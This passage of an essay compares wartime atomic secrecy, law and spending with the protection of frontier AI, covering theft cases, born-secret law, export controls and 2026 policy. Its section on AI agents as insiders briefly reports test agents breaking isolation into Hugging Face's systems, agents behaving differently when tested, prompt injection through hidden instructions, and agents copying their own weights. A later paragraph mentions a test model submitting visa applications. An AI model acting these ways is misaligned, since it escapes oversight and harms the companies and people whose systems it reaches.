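### Theft cases

The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose PDFs Aschenbrenner mentions. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes an initial indictment on four counts of stealing trade secrets while he secretly worked for two companies in China. Prosecutors later brought a wider indictment, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage as well as theft. The files described the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI. Prosecutors also said that he had asked a colleague to scan his badge at the office while he was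 in China, which a guard at Oak Ridge who looked at faces might have noticed.

In another indictment, prosecutors accuse three Silicon Valley engineers of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving some of those secrets to Iran. The engineers are also charged with obstruction of justice, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The case is more about technology companies in general than about frontier models.

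Early in 2023, a hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, the New York Times reported in July 2024. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. On the Manhattan Project, where Groves's agents followed up even careless talk in church, staff would have reported any loss of design information to the security office at once.

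### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him. He has pleaded not guilty. The account that follows is the prosecution's, except where another source is named.

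According to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the room had no security camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him entering and looking behind the television. The same day, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar device with his identity card.

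Officials described the case in terms that suit a superweapon. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the theft of "cutting-edge super intelligence technology" a serious threat to national security. Frudd reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that it showed how far people would go to overtake the United States in AI or stay close to it. At a hearing on 19 October, prosecutors pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

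A month later, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond and said that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to the Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, which cites the New York Times. At the same hearing, the prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. An engineer may have such material for his work, so finding it does not prove theft. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that his lawyer looks forward to defending the case. Alfozan is charged with trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison,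 and his trial is due to begin in January 2027.

Whatever the motive turns out to be, the recorder reveals something about OpenAI's defences. OpenAI found no sign that Alfozan had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data, so the protection of its files may have worked. But executives discussed research and product plans in the room, and a microphone there could have picked up secrets that limits on file transfers don't protect. The company found the device quickly, within about two days. Still, a laboratory that expected foreign spies would have searched such a room routinely and had a camera inside or outside it from the start, whereas OpenAI added one afterwards.

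### AI agents as insiders

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used a productivity tool at work to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. The AZB describes the tool as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence. Groves worried that enemy intelligence would piece together scattered published information. An agent that can read everybody's calendars and documents will do this with company information for any employee who asks, unless its makers prevent it. They have to account for what each employee may see, and also for what an employee could infer from several harmless answers.

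Agents now also do much of the work. To write and test code for a new model, an agent needs access to the company's code, its experimental results and often the computers on which it trains its models. Companies tend to grant this access broadly, because an agent that has to ask a person for every file is less useful. The wartime rules don't help here, because they were designed for people. Groves could check a physicist's past, have him followed and warn him about prison. Developers can only test an agent before they use it and monitor it afterwards, and an agent may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Outsiders can also mislead an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads.

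The formula at the start also fails for copies of one AI model, because it assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak a secret. The copies share the same weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that fools one will probably fool the rest, including those in other compartments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the test was meant to keep them isolated.

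RAND's levels classify attackers by the people, months and dollars they have, which makes it hard to place an AI agent that already works inside the company. Unlike a Manhattan Project employee, the agent is also what its employer is guarding, and if it has access to the weights, it may even be able to copy the file it runs on.

In other respects AI agents are easier to compartmentalize than physicists. A company can start a new copy for each task, give it only the files it needs and delete its memory afterwards. The copy will not resign in protest, as Condon did. AI agents can also help with surveillance, which took the Army hundreds of human agents and years of work. OpenAI said that it used its own models to examine the recorder and work out which employee had planted it. The remaining drawback is that an agent that doesn't know what its calculation is for will probably do it less well,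 as Feynman's soldiers did. A company that believed it was building a superweapon would have reason to accept that loss, at least for the agents that can reach its weights.

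## Born-secret law and the law on AI

Groves had a lot of power over the people who worked for him but very little over anyone else. He could only ask newspapers to avoid the subject, and when the withheld plutonium papers were ready to print in April 1946, Tolman conceded that no law required their authors to consult anyone. Four months later, Congress passed a secrecy law that applied to everyone.

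### Secret unless released

According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill originally had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which called for releasing nuclear information "with the utmost liberality" that national policy allowed. By the time President Truman received the bill, a section called "Control of Information" had replaced that one. Between the two versions, in February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that was after atomic secrets, which helped those who wanted a stricter law.

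In the final text of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress defined restricted data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to generate power. It exempted whatever the new Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, decided it could safely publish.

The definition applied regardless of who produced the data. A chemist working in his own garage who found a better way to separate uranium isotopes would have produced restricted data even if no official knew of him. Lawyers later coined the phrase "born secret" for this effect, but it does not appear in the Act.

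To punish someone for sharing the data, however, prosecutors had to prove something about that person's state of mind:

| Offence | What prosecutors had to prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing or acquiring restricted data | Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it |
| Sharing or acquiring restricted data | Intent to give a foreign nation an advantage | 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
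| Sharing restricted data | Reason to believe that somebody would use it for either purpose | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Producing, possessing or exporting fissionable material without permission | Wilful violation | 5 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

A physicist who discussed such data with a colleague, and had no reason to expect harm, committed none of these crimes. If he had shared the design of a bomb, though, he would have had trouble persuading a jury that he had no reason to expect it. The commission could also ask a court for an injunction to stop anyone who was about to break the law. Its contractors could not show restricted data to anybody until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty".

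Congress told the commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas that science needs and barred it from adding its own secrecy clauses to research contracts. An internal commission paper, which the human-rights organisation ICAAD has put online, concludes that officials had to protect critical information and make the rest public.

### State ownership and patents

The Act also made the commission the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, including any produced later. Private owners received compensation. Only the commission could own plants that made the material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody could import or export the material or help produce it abroad. Even mined uranium ore could not change hands without a licence, unless the quantity was trivial.

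Patents were a problem for Congress because a patent publishes an invention and gives its owner the right to stop others from using it. Congress therefore abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and compensated the owners of existing patents it revoked. Anyone who made such an invention had to describe it to the commission, normally within 60 days, unless they had already described it in a patent application. They could then ask a Patent Compensation Board for an award. A board of this kind heard Lew Kowarski's testimony about the French team in 1967.

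The state monopoly was easy to establish because the government had paid for almost every plant and every gram of plutonium. It had few owners to compensate and no established industry to fight.

### What the 1954 revision opened to industry

By 1954 the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and President Eisenhower wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations at home and abroad. Congress began the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 by stating that atomic energy "is capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". The Act let companies own reactors under a licence, see restricted data about civilian reactors if their staff passed a background check, and patent inventions other than weapons. The government kept ownership of the reactor fuel until 1964.

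Congress also loosened the rules on exchanging information with other nations. In 1946 it had forbidden any exchange on the industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The later version, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*, still forbids the exchange of Restricted Data but allows exceptions under agreements for cooperation.

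Under the 1954 Act, information about nuclear weapons is still born secret. The Act has separate offences for communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing Restricted Data, and it kept the power to seek injunctions.

The 1954 Act may be the better model for AI, which already has a large private industry. An official who thought AI could become a superweapon, but also wanted hospitals and factories to use it, might leave the companies in private hands, license them and make only their most dangerous knowledge secret. The absence of state ownership would then be weak evidence about whether that official saw AI as a potential superweapon.

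### Ordinary classification and private research

Most other government secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An authorised official has to decide that releasing the information could be expected to damage national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or paid for its production. If a physicist outside the government discovers something alarming with her own money, no official can classify it under this order.

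Restricted Data can include information that the US government did not produce. In 2001 the Department of Energy announced that parts of a laser method for enriching uranium were Restricted Data, although a private Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed it.

The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can all restrict information produced by private inventors. A history of classification on the website of the Federation of American Scientists therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the first two as the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Under the 1951 Act, if a defence agency thinks that a patent application would endanger national security, the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. But an official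 has to decide on each application, and an inventor who never applies for a patent never receives an order. AI companies can avoid the Act by keeping their training methods to themselves, as most already do.

Trade-secret law, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding, is now the main protection for those methods. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. But unlike someone who discovers Restricted Data, a company is free to publish its own trade secrets, and information doesn't legally count as a trade secret unless the company takes reasonable steps to protect it.

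### United States v. Progressive

The government has tried only once to use the born-secret doctrine in court to stop the press from publishing. Early in 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was preparing an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist. He had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy obtained a copy, concluded that it contained Restricted Data and asked the editors to remove the data. They refused, and the government sued.

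Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The government argued that the Act allowed an injunction against anyone about to reveal Restricted Data with reason to believe that this would harm the country. It also argued that Morland could be stopped even though he had started from public sources, because someone who combines such sources can arrive at a secret.

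The editors replied that this was prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts almost never allow this under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The editors also argued that the information was already public, and that the Act was too vague and broad for an ordinary writer to know what it prohibited.

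Warren distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical and Congress had passed no law authorising an injunction against them, whereas here it had. He relied on *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 decision in which the Supreme Court had said that the government might stop a newspaper from reporting troop movements in wartime. He also reasoned that wrongly ruling for the government would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to a nuclear war. Rabi had made the same kind of argument to Fermi in 1939.

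The magazine appealed, and an appeals court in Chicago heard the arguments on 13 September. Three days later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter on the same subject by a different private researcher. The injunction could no longer keep the information secret, so the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

The courts have never settled whether born secrecy is constitutional when it covers ideas a private person developed. Warren's order was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, which does not bind other courts. There was no trial to decide how much of the information was already public, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the doctrine.

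The case also revealed a practical weakness in the law, which is that the government needed to see the article before it came out. It did so because a monthly magazine is slow and somebody passed on a copy. AI researchers can post a paper online the evening they finish it, so the government may have no chance to see it first.

### An Atomic Energy Act for AI

A literal translation of the 1946 Act would look something like this:

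| Subject | Rule in 1946 | Equivalent rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Atomic data is secret until the commission releases it | Methods for training the most capable models are secret until an agency releases them, whoever discovers them |
| Scarce input | The commission owns all fissionable material and the plants that make it | The government owns the most advanced AI chips and the factories that make them |
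| Small-scale research | Laboratories may have facilities too small to supply a bomb | Universities may have computers too small to train such a model |
| Patents | None on weapons or on making fissionable material | None on the secret training methods |
| Staff | The FBI investigates people before they see the data | The FBI investigates AI researchers before they see the methods |
| Trade | Nobody may export fissionable material | Nobody may export advanced AI chips |

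The United States has no such law for AI, and several obstacles would make one difficult. Plutonium has few uses, while the chips that train language models are also used to forecast the weather and design drugs. Most of the factories that make the best chips are in Taiwan, where Congress cannot take ownership of them. Private companies own the chips in America, and the Constitution would require the government to pay hundreds of billions of dollars to take them. Thousands of people also know a good deal about training models already. This is a weaker obstacle, because Congress could still make later discoveries secret, as it did in the 1946 Act, a year after the Smyth Report had described much of the bomb project.

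The First Amendment would be a greater obstacle to a born-secret rule for AI than it was for atomic data. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech. A training method is often a few pages of mathematics and code. The government would have to convince a judge that publishing it threatened harm as serious as the harm Judge Warren feared in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), without an event like Hiroshima to cite as evidence.

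Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bomb had destroyed two cities. During the war, Groves and his superiors firmly believed in the weapon, but they had no born-secret law and relied on contracts, wartime powers and requests to editors. Most members of Congress did not know about the project. If people who believe in a weapon usually have no such law before they can demonstrate it, the lack of one for AI today is weak evidence that people don't believe AI is a superweapon. The rules that American officials have adopted, threatened or abandoned are better evidence of what they believe.

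Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, says that officials threatened something like the 1946 Act. On the podcast *Honestly* in December 2024, he said that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had met members of the Biden administration that spring. By his account, the officials told them not to bother financing AI start-ups, because the government would closely control a few large companies. When he objected that the mathematics behind AI was taught everywhere, they supposedly answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics of AI.

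Andreessen did not name the officials or produce a record of the meeting. He criticized the administration's AI policy and supported Trump in the 2024 election, so he had a reason to remember the most alarming version of the conversation.

The administration's public position was also milder. In July 2024 its Commerce Department advised against restricting open model weights for the time being. Whole areas of physics did not disappear in the Cold War either, because the commission had a duty to publish whatever was not critical. A later attempt to review academic cryptography ended in a voluntary arrangement. The officials would have needed a new statute to carry out the threat, because ordinary classification does not cover mathematics that a private company develops with its own money. If Andreessen's account is accurate, it is evidence that some officials had the atomic precedent in mind,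 but not that the government had a plan.

### Chip export controls and the H200

Export controls on chips are the closest thing in American law to the 1946 rules on fissionable material. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials normally refused them. The measure was protective, since its stated purpose was to keep China from using the chips to modernise its military, and it cost American companies sales.

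In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to many countries. The rule did not cover published weights, so a company could have avoided it by publishing its model's weights. Such an exemption would make no sense for bomb designs. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

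The chip controls loosened as well. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than any it could then sell to China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Under a Commerce Department rule that followed in January 2026, officials would now consider each application on its merits, subject to conditions such as testing in the United States and a limit on the number of chips.

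Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. The argument is reasonable for a general-purpose technology, where market share matters, but nobody in 1946 proposed selling plutonium to the Soviet Union for a share of the price. The argument is much harder to reconcile with a belief that the first country to build a powerful enough AI will dominate the rest, because the chips could help China build it first.

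Within the United States, there is no limit on how many chips an American company may buy, whereas in 1946 it could not own any plutonium. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reported that in November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to identify government computers that could support AI research. The order covered computers that the government already had or could use, and it took nothing from private owners.

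Trump has also promoted AI exports directly. The order in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) aims to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide". This differs sharply from the atomic energy law of 1946, but less from that of 1954, after which the United States helped dozens of countries build reactors while keeping weapon designs secret. The AI order would fit that precedent better if a comparable core of AI knowledge were secret by law.

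### The federal measures of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

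Some features of the order would suit a weapon, such as secret tests and a role for an intelligence agency. But developers take part voluntarily, and Trump specified that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued this would slow their releases. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also reports that the period was cut. In 1946 Congress gave itself 90 days to consider each new civilian use of atomic energy before the commission could license anyone.

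The 1946 Act required contractors to protect the government's information, while the 2026 order requires the government to protect the companies' information, with safeguards for their intellectual property and against insiders.

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, mostly changes vocabulary. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", but the legal definition stays the same for now, and it is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new definition for Congress. The order contains no rules on secrecy, and the newspaper describes the new name as an attempt to improve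 the technology's public image. The order is therefore almost no evidence that the government sees AI as a superweapon, even though the name suggests it had recognised a decisive new technology.

Under the White House accord of the same day, the companies have more to do. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. After a meeting with the companies in December, the White House said they would have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and the committee would meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Like Breit's committee, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. But it is meant to keep models under control, whereas Breit wanted to keep knowledge from an enemy.

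### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force is to coordinate the federal effort and ensure that America continues to lead. Its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

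Some of Clayton's statements would fit a belief that AI is a superweapon. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that when he described how he expected to govern AI, he pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Those agencies supervise stock markets and banks, which the state neither owns nor keeps secret.

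The task force has 120 days to report, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the period began when the group adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, so the report is due about 12 February. According to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. They agreed to ask the president's science advisers to study AI risks, and Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other failures. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

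The charter reportedly also raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings. Michael seemed wary of legislation. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, on 4 November he promised to list within a week or two the laws that already apply to AI companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a rule that could kill the industry. By contrast, the sponsors of the 1946 Act had been willing to prevent a private nuclear industry from forming.

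The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's aims as coordinating prosecutions, countering misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its prosecutors have to bring charges under existing offences such as hacking and the theft of trade secrets.

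### Laws that compel disclosure

The federal government relied on voluntary measures, but several states passed binding laws, most of which require companies to reveal more. Tam describes these laws in *United States*, a survey of American rules on frontier AI. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties when it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law that protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels for reporting risks.

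The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose more about their methods. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, including a description of the training process, and give it to European officials on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These rules also apply to American companies that sell in Europe. In 1946, an American who gave a foreign government a description of how to produce plutonium could have been imprisoned for 20 years, or executed if he meant to injure the United States.

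Unlike the 1946 Act, these laws require disclosure, but that is weaker evidence against a belief that AI is a superweapon than it first appears. Companies mostly have to publish information about risks and safeguards, not training details. California lets them remove passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and European officials may not disclose confidential information. A lawmaker could consistently want companies to publish safety reports and keep their training methods secret, which is roughly Kokotajlo's position. The European Act also exempts AI used only for military purposes or national security, so it is little evidence of how European governments regard AI as a weapon.

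The federal government's objections to state laws are more informative. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the new task force has now taken over its work. He objected that a patchwork of state rules burdens companies and slows innovation. A government that saw AI as a superweapon would have objected that the states were forcing companies to reveal military secrets, but the order contains no such objection.

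### Bills for the next Congress

More disclosure laws are likely. On 18 November California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including security standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Tam lists bipartisan proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, for independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and the power to shut down dangerous systems.

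The Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more willing to act. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

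Wiblin thinks some measures could win that much support. He expects majorities in both parties to back restoring and strengthening the chip controls. He also suggests a law requiring companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models. He considers it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights, which would give it fuller access to the best American models than the US government has.

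A law requiring AI companies to secure their model weights would be closer to the atomic precedent than anything Congress has passed on AI, because it would aim to keep a capability from a rival state. Companies would still control the secret, however. They would have to protect their weights from theft, but they could choose to publish them unless Congress also prohibited that.

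## Spending on the bomb and on AI

A law that made companies guard their model weights would cost the government very little. A crash programme would take a lot of money and materials from other uses. Writers usually measure the commitment to the bomb by the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year, which was 0.4% of GDP. Private spending on AI is now well above that share, while federal spending is far below it.

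### From $6,000 to an Army programme

When the Uranium Committee first met on 21 October 1939, the physicists wanted official recognition more than money. Szilard later recalled that they hoped recognition would help them raise private funds, and that government money came up almost by accident. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite, but none of the money had arrived by February 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments on chain reactions between June 1939 and April 1940.

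After the money came, a group of physicists who advised the committee discussed spending about half a million dollars. By Szilard's account, the chairman opened their meeting by announcing it would be their last. If the government spent that much and a chain reaction proved impossible, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that some of the advisers were not American citizens of long standing. Fermi and Szilard were not citizens, and Wigner had only recently become one. The work stopped for about six months, until the new National Defense Research Committee gave Columbia a contract for $40,000.

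The chairman was worried about blame. He might have thought a bomb quite possible and still have refused to fund it, because Congress could punish him for wasting money but not for failing to build a weapon. The tiny budget of 1940 therefore reflects his incentives as well as his doubts.

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb. They thought the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943, and that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million (then about $20 million). Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American Uranium Committee, kept the report in his safe, but American officials acted quickly once it reached them. Vannevar Bush described its conclusions to Roosevelt on 9 October, and Roosevelt approved a larger effort two months before the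 attack on Pearl Harbor.

MAUD's cost estimate was much too low. The Oak Ridge plant K-25, which used the method MAUD had recommended, cost $512 million. American planners also underestimated the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), they first expected to spend about $148 million from 1942 to 1944. The project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, about 15 times as much. Officials might have hesitated longer if they had known the real cost in 1941, so their approval is not evidence that they were already willing to spend billions.

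Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval in December. In between, the Army's Corps of Engineers took over construction. *The insane costs of the first atomic bombs*, on the military website We Are The Mighty, puts the Corps' share of the 1943 budget at $54 million, or 60%, which implies a total of about $90 million. That was over 2,000 times the value of the 1940 Columbia contract.

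### What two billion dollars bought

The usual figure of $2 billion for the Manhattan Project is about right. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion through 1945, and Stine's higher total includes 1946. The Brookings figure leaves out the cost of modifying the aircraft that carried the bombs, which was small by comparison.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that some 80% of the project's spending went on the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium. Oak Ridge took 63% of the total and Hanford 21%, while Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took 4%. He also divides the costs into "plant" and "operations", and finds that 73% went on plant, probably meaning construction and other one-off purchases. The United States was building a system that could go on producing bombs, so the first few bombs were only a small part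 of what it bought.

The project also paid for several methods at once because nobody knew which would work. Oak Ridge had three kinds of plant for enriching uranium, and Hanford made plutonium in case they all failed. The project spent another $27 million on heavy-water plants in case graphite proved a bad moderator for the Hanford reactors. A business that wanted cheap uranium would have tested the methods on a small scale and built only the best one. Paying for duplicates makes sense when a delay could be disastrous, so the duplication is better evidence than the total cost of what officials believed about the bomb.

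Groves remained indifferent to economy until the end. After the July 1945 test, Oppenheimer suggested taking the uranium out of the bomb meant for Hiroshima and using it in several implosion bombs, which each needed less material. Wellerstein recounts in a comment on his article that Groves refused because the change would take time.

The bomb project's dollar cost doesn't capture the whole commitment, because wartime America was short of workers and materials. Wellerstein gives a workforce of around 130,000, a little under 0.1% of the population. He also cites research estimating that the project used 0.9% of the electricity generated nationally, far below the one-seventh that some popular accounts give for Oak Ridge alone. Groves wrote that defence projects wanted far more copper than the country could supply, in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in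 defense projects far exceeded* (2025). His engineers therefore borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnets of one uranium plant. They later returned nearly all of it, so the accounts show very little of this contribution.

Soon after Groves took over in September 1942, he got permission to use AAA, the highest priority rating for war supplies. A contractor who received an AAA order had to fill it before other orders, even if that delayed a ship or a tank. Groves was supposed to use the rating only when he could not get supplies otherwise, but the government would hardly have given it to him if it had doubted the bomb.

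### The peak-year share

Stine calculates that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal outlays in its most expensive year. Her table gives that year as 1946, but Brookings and Ord say 1944. The 1946 date seems to be a mistake, because her percentages imply that federal outlays were about 40% of GDP. Outlays were a little over 40% of GDP in 1944 but only about a quarter in 1946. GDP was about $224 billion in 1944, so the project cost roughly $0.9 billion that year, nearly half of what it spent through the end of 1945.

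The bomb took 1.0% of the government's budget, and several other weapons cost more. In 1996 prices, Brookings puts spending on the bomb up to August 1945 at $20 billion, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $24 billion for small arms (excluding ammunition). The B-29 bomber also cost more than the bomb. Roosevelt and his advisers could believe that the bomb might be decisive and still spend more on weapons they were sure would work. After a certain point, extra money also could not have produced plutonium much sooner.

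A large share of spending doesn't prove that a government believes in a superweapon either. The Apollo programme also peaked at 0.4% of GDP, according to Stine, and its share of federal outlays was 2.2%, more than twice the bomb's. The government wanted to beat the Soviet Union in space for prestige and technology, but it didn't expect the Moon landing to give it military power over all rivals.

The peak also shows that spending follows what leaders believe about an enemy, even when they are wrong. American scientists and officials feared that Germany might get the bomb first, but German leaders had decided against a full-scale programme in 1942, two years before American spending peaked.

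### The wartime share at today's GDP

An observer could compare a 1944 programme with a 2026 one by adjusting for prices or by taking the same share of the economy. Adjusting for prices gives a surprisingly small number, which depends on the index. Stine's $2.2 billion becomes $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Wellerstein uses an index of factory workers' pay to convert the lower Brookings total into $30 billion in 2012 dollars. In an earlier post, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), he preferred an index covering the whole economy to consumer prices because "atomic bombs are not really consumer goods". Amazon alone made capital investments of $75.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than either figure for the whole Manhattan Project, even after adjusting for inflation since 2008 and 2012.

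But the American economy of 1944 was much smaller than today's, so the same steel and labour took up a larger share of it. Measuring spending as a share of GDP accounts for this. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written by Berg and Ho (2025) for the research institute Epoch AI, puts 0.4% of GDP at about $122 billion in mid-2025, which implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion.

More recent growth figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that measures GDP, can bring this up to date. BEA reported that GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 8.3% in the third quarter of 2025, and BEA put the rate for the fourth quarter at 4.2%. The next rate was 5.8%, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). For the second quarter of 2026 BEA reported real growth of 2.2%, and with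 price rises of nearly 3%, which is an assumption, growth in current dollars would be about 5%. Finally, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 6.2%. Because these are annual rates, each quarter contributes only the fourth root of its growth factor:

GDP = $30.5 trillion × (1.083 × 1.042 × 1.058 × 1.05 × 1.062)^(1/4) ≈ $32.8 trillion

0.4% × $32.8 trillion ≈ $131 billion

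If the assumed rate is wrong by two percentage points, the answer changes by less than $1 billion.

The share of the federal budget gives a lower figure. Federal outlays were about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025, and 1.0% of that is $70 billion. The two figures differ because the wartime government spent over 40% of GDP, while today's spends less than a quarter. The GDP share better measures how much of the country's resources a programme used, while the budget share better measures how highly the government prioritised it.

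### What a national AI project could buy

Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power a national AI project could buy if the government started it, combined the private sector's chips and spent a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo years. They did not predict or recommend such a project. Their main calculation used $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, the share they give for all of NASA at its peak. Stine's figure for Apollo is lower because it covers only part of NASA.

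Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Berg and Ho assumed three years of purchases and a training run of 100 days:

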